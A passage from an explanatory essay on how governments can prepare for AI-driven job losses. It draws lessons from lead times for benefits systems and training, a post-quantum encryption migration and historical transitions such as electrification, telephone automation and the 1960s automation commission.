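Training programs can be just as slow. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2026, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak described reforms that opened student funding to people who change careers later in life. The main reform, the Lifelong Learning Entitlement, lets adults in England borrow for short courses as well as full degrees. The government announced it in September 2020, and the first courses are due to start in January 2027.

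Changes to what schools teach take even longer to affect the workforce. England began reviewing its national curriculum in July 2024 and plans to start teaching the new one in September 2028. A child who enters secondary school that month at age 11 will leave at 18, in 2035.

| Preparation | Begun | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts benefits system | 2007 | July 2013 | about 6 years |
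| EU rules for high-risk AI | April 2021 | August 2026 as first planned, December 2027 or later if postponed | 5 to 7 years |
| England's adult study loans | September 2020 | January 2027 (planned) | over 6 years |
| England's school curriculum | July 2024 | September 2028 (planned) | about 4 years, plus 7 until the first pupils leave |

Four cases can't establish an average, and governments sometimes move much faster. On March 20, 2020, the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers idled by the pandemic, and employers could claim the money a month later. The tax authority managed this largely because employers had been reporting every worker's pay to it electronically since 2013, through a system that the government had built slowly and for other reasons.

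### How disagreement affects political will

Lead times start only when somebody decides to begin preparing, and disagreement among experts can delay that decision. Even when most experts support a measure, that is evidently not enough to get it adopted. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 71.8 percent of economists supported a retraining program for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, but they saw only a 10 percent chance that the government would adopt it. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, said at the Hoover event that she had been urging governors to get their states ready for AI. Many agreed to work with her but asked her not to use the word "AI", because their constituents hate it so much.

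Expert disagreement can also serve as an excuse for delay, since a legislator who doesn't want to pay for higher benefits can find an economist who expects few layoffs. One way to tell an excuse from honest caution is to ask the legislator what evidence would change their mind and when it is likely to arrive, because someone who is really waiting to learn more should have an answer.

Not knowing who will lose can make agreement easier. Suppose AI will take the jobs of 10 out of 100 workers who are all equally at risk. If each pays 1 into a fund, the 10 who lose their jobs can receive 10 each. Most people would rather pay a small certain amount than risk a large loss, so nearly everyone has a reason to join. Once the 10 are known, the other 90 would be paying for nothing and could vote the fund down. This argument for starting early has already weakened, since a plumber and an insurance clerk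 can both make a reasonable guess about whose job is more exposed.

Uncertainty can also block a reform that would help most people, as the economists Raquel Fernández and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991. Suppose a reform would make 60 of 100 workers better off by 3 each and the other 40 worse off by 2 each. If everyone knew who would gain and who would lose, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose 45 workers know they will gain, while the other 55 know only that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each of the 55 expects an average loss of about 0.6, so the reform fails by 55 votes to 45. People who don't know whether they will gain or lose are therefore more likely to support measures that compensate losers, but may oppose measures that create winners and losers, such as moving money from universities to vocational courses.

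### Measures that fit several futures

In *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), an April paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Teddy Tawil looks for policies that people can support without settling their differences. He divides the debate into three camps. The "alarmed" think AI will replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The "patient", who include Narayanan and Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades or longer. The "excited" think AI will create more work for people than it eliminates, though some of them, such as Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist David Autor, consider this possible rather than assured.

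The camps disagree about how quickly capable AI will reach workplaces and whether new jobs will appear fast enough to replace the old ones. Tawil points out that they could all be right in turn. Adoption might be slow for years, as the patient camp expects, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles and what the alarmed camp fears or the excited camp hopes for suddenly happens.

Tawil recommends collecting better data and running pilots of wage insurance and short training programs. If wage insurance covered half of a worker's lost pay, a clerk who moved from a job at $50,000 a year to one at $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year for a limited time. The United States had a small program of this kind for older workers displaced by trade, but it lost its authority to admit new groups of workers in July 2022. He cites research suggesting that wage insurance raised the long-term earnings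 of workers who lost jobs to trade.

Portable benefits would also help people who change jobs. These are pensions, health insurance or paid leave that belong to the worker, so a clerk who leaves an insurer to work for several small firms keeps them. For decades, American construction workers have had benefit plans shared among many employers.

These measures are useful in all three futures, but not equally:

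| Measure | AI replaces many workers within about a decade | Change takes several decades | New jobs outnumber lost ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Gives earlier warning | Helps avoid needless emergency spending | Shows where work is growing |
| Wage insurance | Helps only those who find another job | Helps clerks who move to worse-paid work | Makes it less risky to change occupation |
| Short training courses | May teach skills that AI soon acquires | Can follow employers' needs | Help fill the new jobs |
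| Portable benefits | Help little without income to pay into them | Protect people between employers | Support people who start businesses |

The first column is the weak one because wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no work, the outcome that people alarmed about AI fear most. Tawil calls his proposals deliberately modest. They are worth their cost in every scenario, but they would not be enough in the worst one, which would require unemployment insurance that can pay very large numbers of people for a long time.

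### Which indicators to watch

Tawil wants governments and researchers to track how capable and reliable AI is at real work, how quickly the earliest adopters are putting it to use, and whether it is assisting workers or replacing them. Wages, job advertisements and output in occupations exposed to AI could help show which it is doing. He also suggests that the Labor Department work with AI developers and payroll companies, because the Census Bureau's main question covers whether a firm uses AI but not how much.

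No single indicator is reliable enough for a government to decide how urgently to prepare. In March 2026, judges rated OpenAI's newest model as good as or better than experienced professionals on 83 percent of a set of work tasks, which took people seven hours on average. In the same month, the best system on another test could do only about 4 percent of complicated freelance projects to a professional standard. A government would have prepared much more urgently if it had watched only the first test than if it had watched only the second. The two results are compatible because the freelance projects were longer, usually taking people several days. They suggest that AI systems that spring could do many separate tasks but still failed at long pieces of work.

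In *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, the Brussels think tank CFG also recommends that the European Union stress-test the institutions that would have to respond to job losses, as regulators do with banks. The tests would be based on a future in which half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. One question is whether benefit and retraining programs could cope if finance, administration and professional services all lost jobs at once. Running a stress test doesn't require anyone to think such a future likely. It costs little and may reveal a problem that takes years to fix, such as a benefits computer system that fails when claims triple.

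### What to start first

A government can use the option-value reasoning described earlier to sort its preparations. It can start measures that are cheap or easy to undo now, and wait for better evidence before starting expensive ones that work quickly. The lead times below for computers and schools come from the cases above, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Preparation | Cost | Can the government undo it? | Lead time |
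|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test of benefits | Low | Yes | Months |
| Better data on AI at work | Low | Yes | Months to 2 years |
| Pilot of wage insurance | Fairly low | Yes | 2 to 4 years, including results |
| Rules for automatic extra benefits | Low until they take effect | Yes, by changing the law | 1 to 2 years if the computers can cope |
| Portable benefits | Moderate | Hard once people depend on them | Several years |
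| New benefits computers | High | No | About 6 years |
| New school curriculum | Moderate | Slowly | 4 years, plus 7 for the first pupils |

Replacing a state's benefits computers is the difficult case because it is slow, expensive and irreversible, but the state can commit the money in stages. Suppose the project takes six years and costs 60, of which the first two years of planning and cleaning up old records cost only 5. If the state does that work now, it can decide at the end of 2028 whether to spend the other 55, and will then be four years from a working system instead of six. The plan may need changes by then, so the real gain is probably somewhat smaller than two years, but cleaner records would also help the old system.

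### Policies that switch on automatically

A legislature can also agree on a response before it agrees on a forecast, by passing a law that takes effect only when an indicator crosses a threshold. Under Senator Wyden's proposal, for example, the longest benefits would take effect at 8.5 percent unemployment. Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, told the Hoover audience it was very important to have a "state-dependent response thought out ahead of time", meaning one that depends on the condition of the economy.

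Disagreement makes a law like this easier to pass. Suppose the extra benefits would cost $10 billion if they took effect. A legislator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that expects a cost of $1 billion, while one who thinks the chance is 60 percent expects $6 billion but believes the country will probably need the benefits. Both can vote for the same law, and it will cost little if the skeptic is right.

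The threshold is hard to choose. The median economist in Karger's survey expected unemployment of only 6 percent even if AI progress was rapid, so most states might never reach the 8.5 percent threshold. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work, although they may need help more than those still looking.

A law could respond to the change in unemployment instead. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send people money automatically when

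**latest three-month average unemployment rate − lowest such average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points.**

A rise in unemployment from 5 to 6 percent within a year would meet this condition. The same rise over four years would not, because the rate would increase by only a quarter of a point in any 12 months. The rule can also give false alarms, as it did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed.

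An indicator of AI use would react earlier, but it is sensitive to how the survey question is worded. A law set to take effect once 15 percent of businesses used AI would have done so in late 2025 largely because the Census Bureau changed its question.

Having several thresholds would probably protect best against these errors. An early, unreliable signal, such as a fall in junior hiring, could trigger cheap steps like recruiting staff for benefits offices, while only a clear rise in unemployment would trigger the expensive payments. A false alarm would then cost little. But the payments would still require computer systems that can handle them, and a state may need six years to build those, with or without thresholds.

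### What retraining can achieve

Economists in the survey supported retraining more than any other policy. They expected it to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point in the rapid scenario, or about 2.76 million people, and annual economic growth by 0.2 points. Participation was 2.2 points lower in that scenario than in the slow one, so retraining would close a little less than half of the gap. The economists liked universal basic income much less, expecting it to reduce participation by 2 points.

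Raising labor force participation by one percentage point would be a great achievement for a training program. If a good program makes each trainee 10 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force, the government would have to train 27.6 million people, equal to about a sixth of the current labor force, to add the 2.76 million workers needed for that gain. England took more than six years to set up its adult study loans, so it would be very hard to have a program of that size running by 2030.

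Evaluations of past programs are mixed. A study by the economist Benjamin Hyman found that workers who received training and other support through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lose jobs to imports, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not. But the yearly gain had shrunk to almost nothing by the end of that period. Tawil also reports that the effects of an important American program faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. In a large randomized trial of federal job training, access to money for courses raised neither employment nor earnings within 30 months. Help from job counselors cost much less and did raise earnings.

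Programs that train people for a particular industry, using courses that employers help design, have done better in randomized trials, and several raised earnings by more than 10 percent. But they usually select applicants who are likely to finish, and nobody has shown that they would work as well for millions of displaced clerks. Some of the best results came from training for computer support jobs, which are now among those exposed to AI.

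Tawil notes that technical and health courses have tended to raise wages, while courses in sales and other services have not. But technical occupations also look especially exposed to AI, which is the main difficulty with using the past as a guide. Tawil therefore prefers short courses and on-the-job training, which employers can change quickly, to a central plan for the jobs of the future. The evaluations of retraining do not refute the forecast by Karger's economists, because they mostly measure earnings and the forecast is about participation. They do suggest that the forecast assumes retraining would work on an untested scale.

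### Preparing encryption for an unknown date

Computer security is an unusually well-documented case of institutions preparing for a danger without knowing when it would come. Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else online. The most widely used methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which calculates using the behavior of particles such as atoms and photons, could solve some of those problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, and experts have disagreed for decades about when anyone will.

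In 2016, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets technical standards, invited cryptographers to submit encryption methods that quantum computers should not be able to break. It did this without waiting for experts to agree on when quantum computers would be able to break existing methods. Other researchers spent years attacking the candidates, and NIST published the first three finished standards for this "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024. Companies and governments then still had to replace the old methods in their products and networks.

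Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test of whether such a replacement will be late. According to Mosca's inequality, there is a problem if

**time the data must stay secret + time needed to migrate > time until someone can break the old encryption.**

This is the lead-time condition with an extra term for secrecy. Suppose a hospital needs five years to change its encryption, and its records must stay secret for 20 years. The last record it sends under the old method goes out in year 5 and must stay secret until year 25. If an attacker copies that record and can break the old method in year 15, they can read it ten years too soon. Because attackers can store encrypted data and wait, the hospital has to finish migrating long before the first quantum computer can break its old encryption. American officials say foreign adversaries are already storing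 data this way, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

Replacing the methods that prove identity is less urgent. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it agrees on a secret key to encrypt the traffic and checks a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. To impersonate the bank, an attacker must forge the certificate at the time of the connection, so a recording made years earlier doesn't help. The secrecy term is therefore close to zero for certificates, which is a good reason to replace the key agreement first.

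The internet company Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has partly moved to post-quantum encryption. By early December 2026, 73 percent of the connections people made to its network used post-quantum key agreement, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). All of those connections still used older certificates. Cloudflare also connects to each website's own server, and that second connection may use older encryption throughout, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026).

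Governments had set later deadlines. Matishak and Martin write that a June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish migrating to post-quantum methods, but required the most important systems to have new key agreement by 2030 and new digital signatures by 2031. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for national security systems must use post-quantum methods from January 1, 2027, and that Google had chosen 2029 for its own migration.

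### The danger arrives from another direction

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there from the start. The companies did not identify the affected cryptography or publish their methods, but they said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

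They had told the American government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency and two other agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Outside experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to hurry, as Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

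For more than 30 years, people planning the migration had mainly tried to guess when a quantum computer would arrive. AI has now given them another way for the old encryption to fail. A second danger can only bring the expected date of failure forward. If a quantum computer had a 10 percent chance of breaking a method by some date, and a mathematical discovery had a separate 10 percent chance, the combined chance would be

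**1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.**

Those odds are invented, but they show why a forecast about one cause can make people overconfident about the time they have.

Because the replacement standards were ready, Anthropic and OpenAI could plan to finish migrating by mid-2027 instead of several years later, and to convert their most critical systems before that. After almost a decade of work, Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026). The search for the standards took eight years, so if NIST had waited for experts to agree on when quantum computers would arrive, the companies would have had no finished standards to migrate to.

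A wage insurance pilot could similarly give governments a tested design to expand quickly, whether layoffs came from AI or an ordinary recession. But a legislature would have to fund the expansion, a step Cloudflare didn't need to replace its encryption, so the tested design would save governments less time than the encryption standards saved Cloudflare.

Luck also played a part. Days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards. The attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards, but Otto reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. A future discovery could affect the new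 methods more seriously, so security specialists advise organizations to keep track of where they use each method and make it easy to replace. Benefits agencies could likewise design their computer systems so that staff can change payment rules without rebuilding the system.

Much of the migration is unfinished. Cloudflare hopes to be ready to issue post-quantum website certificates by the end of March 2027, but browsers must also accept them. Some older equipment can't be updated, and the operators of power grids and other essential services may lack the money or staff to move as fast as a technology company. Where an upgrade isn't yet possible, the NSA suggests using longer keys with an established method as a stopgap.

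Upgrading encryption cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2027 will protect the records it sends from then on, but anyone who copied the records it sent in 2025 will be able to read them if the old encryption is broken.

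## What earlier technological transitions show

NIST began looking for new encryption methods years before anyone knew when the old ones would fail. Societies facing other new technologies have often had as much time to prepare, but they have not always used it. The relevant questions for each earlier case are how long the change took, what people expected, and whether anyone prepared in that time.

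### Why electricity took forty years to transform factories

Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879. By 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The economist Paul David compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers in *Computer and Dynamo*, and people who expect AI to spread slowly have since cited electricity.

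David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factories were slow to benefit from electric motors. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from long overhead shafts and belts. Many owners kept this arrangement when they bought electric motors, using each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings that did not have to support heavy shafts, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

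That meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still worked. Electricity was also fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities cut their prices sharply in real terms. After the First World War, mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, and firms invested heavily in new plants. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

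During electricity's first three decades or so in factories, before the First World War, manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labor and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and the acceleration reached 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Compounded, these rates give growth of at most 35 percent over the thirty years and at least 63 percent over the ten. A forecast of electricity's effect based on those first thirty years would have been far too low for the 1920s.

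Factory owners used the long delay in electrification to learn how to design an electric plant. Workers were mostly lucky, because the fastest change came when labor was scarce and wages were rising. Immigration restrictions contributed to that scarcity, but Congress had not passed them to make electrification easier.

### A slow change that still hurt a generation

British industrialization took even longer, and it shows that gradual change can be hard on the people who live through it. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent but the average real wage, meaning what pay could buy, rose by only 12 percent, according to Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the workers' poverty in 1845. Yearly growth rates show when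 the pause was worst:

| Period | Output per worker, yearly growth | Real wage, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The average wage did not buy more than it had in 1800 until 1830, when someone who had started work at 15 in 1800 was 45. Productivity grew during those years, but slowly by modern standards.

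In Allen's explanation, new machines made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent, and profits grew from a fifth of national income to over two fifths. Owners reinvested much of this money, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show, though Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but he finds that their share of national income changed little. This can happen when the things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. A weaver who receives the same share of the cloth's value can then afford less bread. Crafts's finding weakens the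 case as a warning about labor-saving machines, though the slow growth in purchasing power was a hardship for workers whatever its cause.

The leading economists of the time noticed that wages were lagging but misjudged how long this would last. David Ricardo first expected workers to share in the gains from machinery, then said in 1821 that he had changed his mind. Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx all thought wages would stay flat as capitalism developed, though for different reasons. Engels published his book at about the time when wages began to catch up.

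Parliament responded slowly. It limited the working hours of apprentices in textile mills in 1802, but it did not appoint professional inspectors to enforce such limits until 1833. In 1834 it made poor relief harsher. It made school compulsory in England only in 1880.

### The telephone operators

The first automatic telephone exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, and the last American operators who connected local calls by hand worked until the 1980s. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, economist Raghuram Rajan and law student Akhil Rajan cite the operators' long survival as a sign that inertia will slow AI too. But in any one city the change could happen overnight. Once AT&T had given its customers phones with dials and switched the exchange over, it no longer needed most of the local operators.

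*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses those switches to study how automation affects workers. In 1920 AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for women. Over the next twenty years the industry automated exchanges serving more than half of the network. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the conversion dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940, because a smaller city usually converted all its telephones at once.

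The study examined separately what happened to women who were already operators and to girls who grew up after the jobs had gone. For the younger women, it compared successive age groups in each city before and after its switch, using cities of similar size that had not switched as a control. Employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both sets of cities beforehand. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time, but turnover was high, so their loss may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in an age group.

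Even so, young women's overall employment did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid work in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers who had become available. The limited wage records show no large fall in pay. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

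Following the existing operators was harder, because women usually changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in successive censuses. They compared operators with working women of the same age, race, family situation and neighborhood, both in cities that automated and in cities that did not. Ten years later, operators whose city had automated were less likely to have a job, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working.

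*Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* recalls that many people in the 1920s and 1930s feared these first jobs were gone for good and nothing would replace them. They were wrong about the next generation, but the women at the switchboards had good reason to worry. Government had made little provision for them. Congress did not create a national system of unemployment insurance until 1935, and most states paid their first benefits in 1938 or 1939.

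So far the payroll data on AI show the reverse pattern, with a gap for young workers and none for experienced ones. This may be because employers adopt the technology differently. AT&T removed a whole occupation from a city in one step, while a firm using AI can keep its experienced clerks and stop hiring trainees. If AI later becomes good enough to replace the clerks too, they may fare more like the operators than today's figures suggest.

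### The automation debate of the 1960s

The closest precedent for the present argument comes from the United States, where unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961 during a recession, and many people blamed automation, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). President Kennedy asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand workers, and Congress passed a training act in 1962.

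Experts disagreed about how fast machines would improve and what would follow. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought they would gradually make human labor redundant. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, yet he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the atomic bomb. The sociologist Daniel Bell dismissed talk of a jobless population as silly but expected that many older workers would never find suitable work again and that some regions would decline. In *Automation Anxiety*, Akst (2013) judges that Bell came closest to being right.

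Their argument had the same structure as today's. Simon expected faster progress than almost anyone but was relaxed about jobs, so how much disruption people expected could not be inferred from how soon they expected capable machines.

In March 1964 President Johnson asked Congress for a commission on automation (Johnson, 1964, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*). The same month the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 activists, academics and technologists, told him that computers were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that every family should have a guaranteed income. The commission had 14 members from business, unions, universities and civil rights groups. It started work in January 1965 and published its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966), thirteen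 months later.

The commission rejected both the idea that machines were about to make employment obsolete and the complacent view that they caused no serious problems. It found that output per hour had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the decades before. This was not a sharp break, and the commission expected none in the next ten years. In one sample of 20 major innovations, the time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. The commission concluded that any discovery likely to matter much by 1976 was probably already in commercial development.

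It blamed high unemployment on weak demand, using simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and the number of workers also grows, the economy has to expand just to keep everyone employed:

**output growth that keeps unemployment steady = productivity growth + labor force growth − yearly fall in working hours**

From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year, about 0.4 points too little to keep unemployment from rising. Growth then picked up to more than 4.5 percent, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, while machines kept improving. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," but accepted that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, and where.

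This was strong evidence about the machines of the 1960s. But the calculation assumes that firms need more workers when people buy more. If AI could do the additional work as well and as cheaply as a person, faster growth would not bring the jobs back.

### What happened to the recommendations

The commission's proposals were far more radical than its calm diagnosis. It wanted the government to be an employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs costing $2 billion. It also proposed a minimum income for families, 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match people with jobs, and permanent help for families who had to move to find work. It had already urged Congress to improve unemployment insurance, which replaced about 35 percent of a worker's earnings on average, compared with more than 50 percent in countries such as Sweden and West Germany.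 Senator Wyden's bill addresses much the same weakness sixty years later.

Five members, three of them union leaders, complained that the report lacked urgency. They thought the economic problems were solvable and that the real obstacles were "essentially political."

They were largely right. By the time the report appeared, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent and spending on the Vietnam War was pushing it lower. *The Ideological Boundary Condition on Great Society Employment Policy* (2018) describes how Johnson repeatedly turned down proposals for public jobs. He preferred policies such as training and tax cuts, which left the labor market working much as before. In January 1968 he appointed another commission to study income support for two years, according to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*.

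President Nixon then proposed an income floor of $2,400 a year for a family of four (Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill*). The House passed it, but it failed in the Senate Finance Committee in 1970 and 1971 and was dead by 1972 (Nixon Library's *Welfare Reform*, 2023). Congress did create a guaranteed minimum in 1972 for old, blind or disabled people. Free education through the fourteenth year never became national policy.

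Public jobs programs got further. A July 1971 law funded about 150,000 jobs over two years, mainly in response to layoffs in the aerospace and defense industries (Nixon Foundation's *RN Signs Emergency Employment Act*, 2010). A later program supported more than 700,000 jobs at its peak in 1978. Congress ended it in 1981, two years after American manufacturing employment peaked and began a long decline.

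Akst's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) argues that Americans had largely stopped debating automation by the time it began to take a heavy toll on industry, after the recession of 1973 and 1974. Wages stagnated for people in the middle of the labor market, whose work was easier to automate. Akst cites an estimate that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for men who had not finished high school. Imports and other changes also contributed to the decline.

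The commission's forecast was fairly accurate for the ten years Congress had asked about, but much of the harm came afterward. There was also time to prepare, since a six-year project started when the report came out would have finished in early 1972, almost two years before the recession began. The effort ended because the labor market was good. Public worry about automation had risen and fallen with the unemployment rate, which was a poor guide to what machines would do next.

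The 1960s show that slow change does not guarantee that people will prepare for it. Fears of mass unemployment proved wrong, and the economy kept creating jobs. But the experts who correctly said there was time to prepare could not get anyone to do so.

### A problem with a deadline and one without

Governments and firms behaved very differently when they knew the date of a potential disruption. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out in the 1970s, but most organizations left the repairs until the second half of the 1990s. They then worked quickly because the deadline was certain. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

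Very little went wrong because of the Y2K bug, and people still argue about why. Skeptics point out that Italy, South Korea and many small businesses did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the spending answer that some of those countries depended less on old computers, and that late starters benefited from software that others had already corrected. Some uncorrected errors caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Repairing hospital and banking systems was probably worth the money, while some other spending was probably excessive. Successful prevention leaves little evidence of what it prevented, so a government that prepares well for AI layoffs may also be accused of wasting money.

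Britain had no deadline for acting on the dangers of asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers examined, and Britain began to control dust in some factories the next year. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, another deadly cancer, in 1960. Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. Because mesothelioma usually develops decades after exposure, about 2,500 people a year in Britain were still dying of it in the 2010s.

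The lack of a deadline only partly explains the delay. A bank that repaired its computers for the year 2000 was protecting itself, while an asbestos manufacturer that controlled its dust was paying to protect other people. Some manufacturers also concealed what they knew. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI is closer to the manufacturer, since the clerks bear most of the loss. Disruption from AI also has no fixed date, but lawmakers can set a deadline for preparing, as Wyden's bill does.

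### Reasons to expect a faster change, and reasons not to

AI differs from these older technologies in ways that could shorten the wait. AT&T had to build and install switching equipment in one exchange after another. An AI developer with enough computers to run a new model can offer it to customers around the world on the same day. Customers also have most of the equipment they need. An insurance clerk's files, for example, are already on a computer.

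The most important difference from earlier technologies is that AI may help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects an insurer's old databases, test it and draft new procedures for the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is weakest here, because this help could speed up the kind of reorganization that took factories so long. The effect may still be limited, as it has been in software, where the number of releases has grown far less than the amount of code.

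Adoption also takes time because someone has to be responsible when AI wrongly refuses a claim, and regulators, courts and customers have to accept the arrangement. The Rajans note that established companies can keep their customers even with older technology, because their procedures make their service reliable. This reduces the pressure to adopt AI quickly.

A rough calculation suggests that faster installation matters less than faster adaptation. Suppose an older technology took 30 years to transform office work, 10 to make and install the equipment and 20 to reorganize the work, settle the law and win people's trust. If AI cuts the first stage to one year but not the second, the change still takes 21 years. To finish within the six years a state may need to prepare, the second stage would have to shrink to five. Cheap copying and existing devices cannot do that by themselves. A very fast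 change would therefore require AI to greatly speed up reorganization, or firms to be able to replace people without reorganizing much.

### What a few cases cannot settle

The 1966 commission warned that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive." Most people who cite electricity rely on fewer cases than the commission had. One of its studies covered 12 innovations in four industries. After the first firm adopted an innovation, half of the industry took from one to 15 years to follow, so an average would have been little use in planning for the next innovation.

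Electrification, British industrialization, dial telephones and postwar automation all took decades to run their course. Suppose, generously, that they were a random sample, and that one in five such transitions is actually fast. The chance of drawing four slow ones in a row would be

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%.**

Four slow transitions are quite compatible with a 20 percent chance that the next one is fast, which is enough to affect what a government should prepare for. The sample is also not random. Historians chose these cases because they were large and well documented, and writers on AI then select among them to make a point.

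The length of a transition also depends on which event is counted as its start. Electricity took about 40 years to get from Edison's bulb to the factory boom of the 1920s. The same delay for AI would end in 2062 if it started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in 2052 if it started in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. If it started in the mid-1950s, when researchers first used the name "artificial intelligence", it would have ended in the 1990s.

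The economist Wassily Leontief raised a deeper problem in his December 1966 review of the commission's report for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a similar commission meeting in 1907 to study the employment of horses. The number of American horses had long been rising, and they were eating better and working shorter hours. The commission would have seen a few cars on the roads but no tractors, and would probably have forecast more work for horses on the expanding farms. Horse numbers began to fall after 1910, and government spending could not have kept the horses employed.

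Conversable Economist gives the usual reply that people have often called their own time unique and have usually been wrong. The American economy has absorbed one new technology after another without a lasting rise in unemployment. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment, but demand for horses' labor had also held up until 1910. Leontief did not expect people to lose their work as horses did, because people can vote. He thought the important question was how to divide income between workers and the owners of the machines, and he complained that the commission had not asked it.

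## What individuals can do while experts disagree

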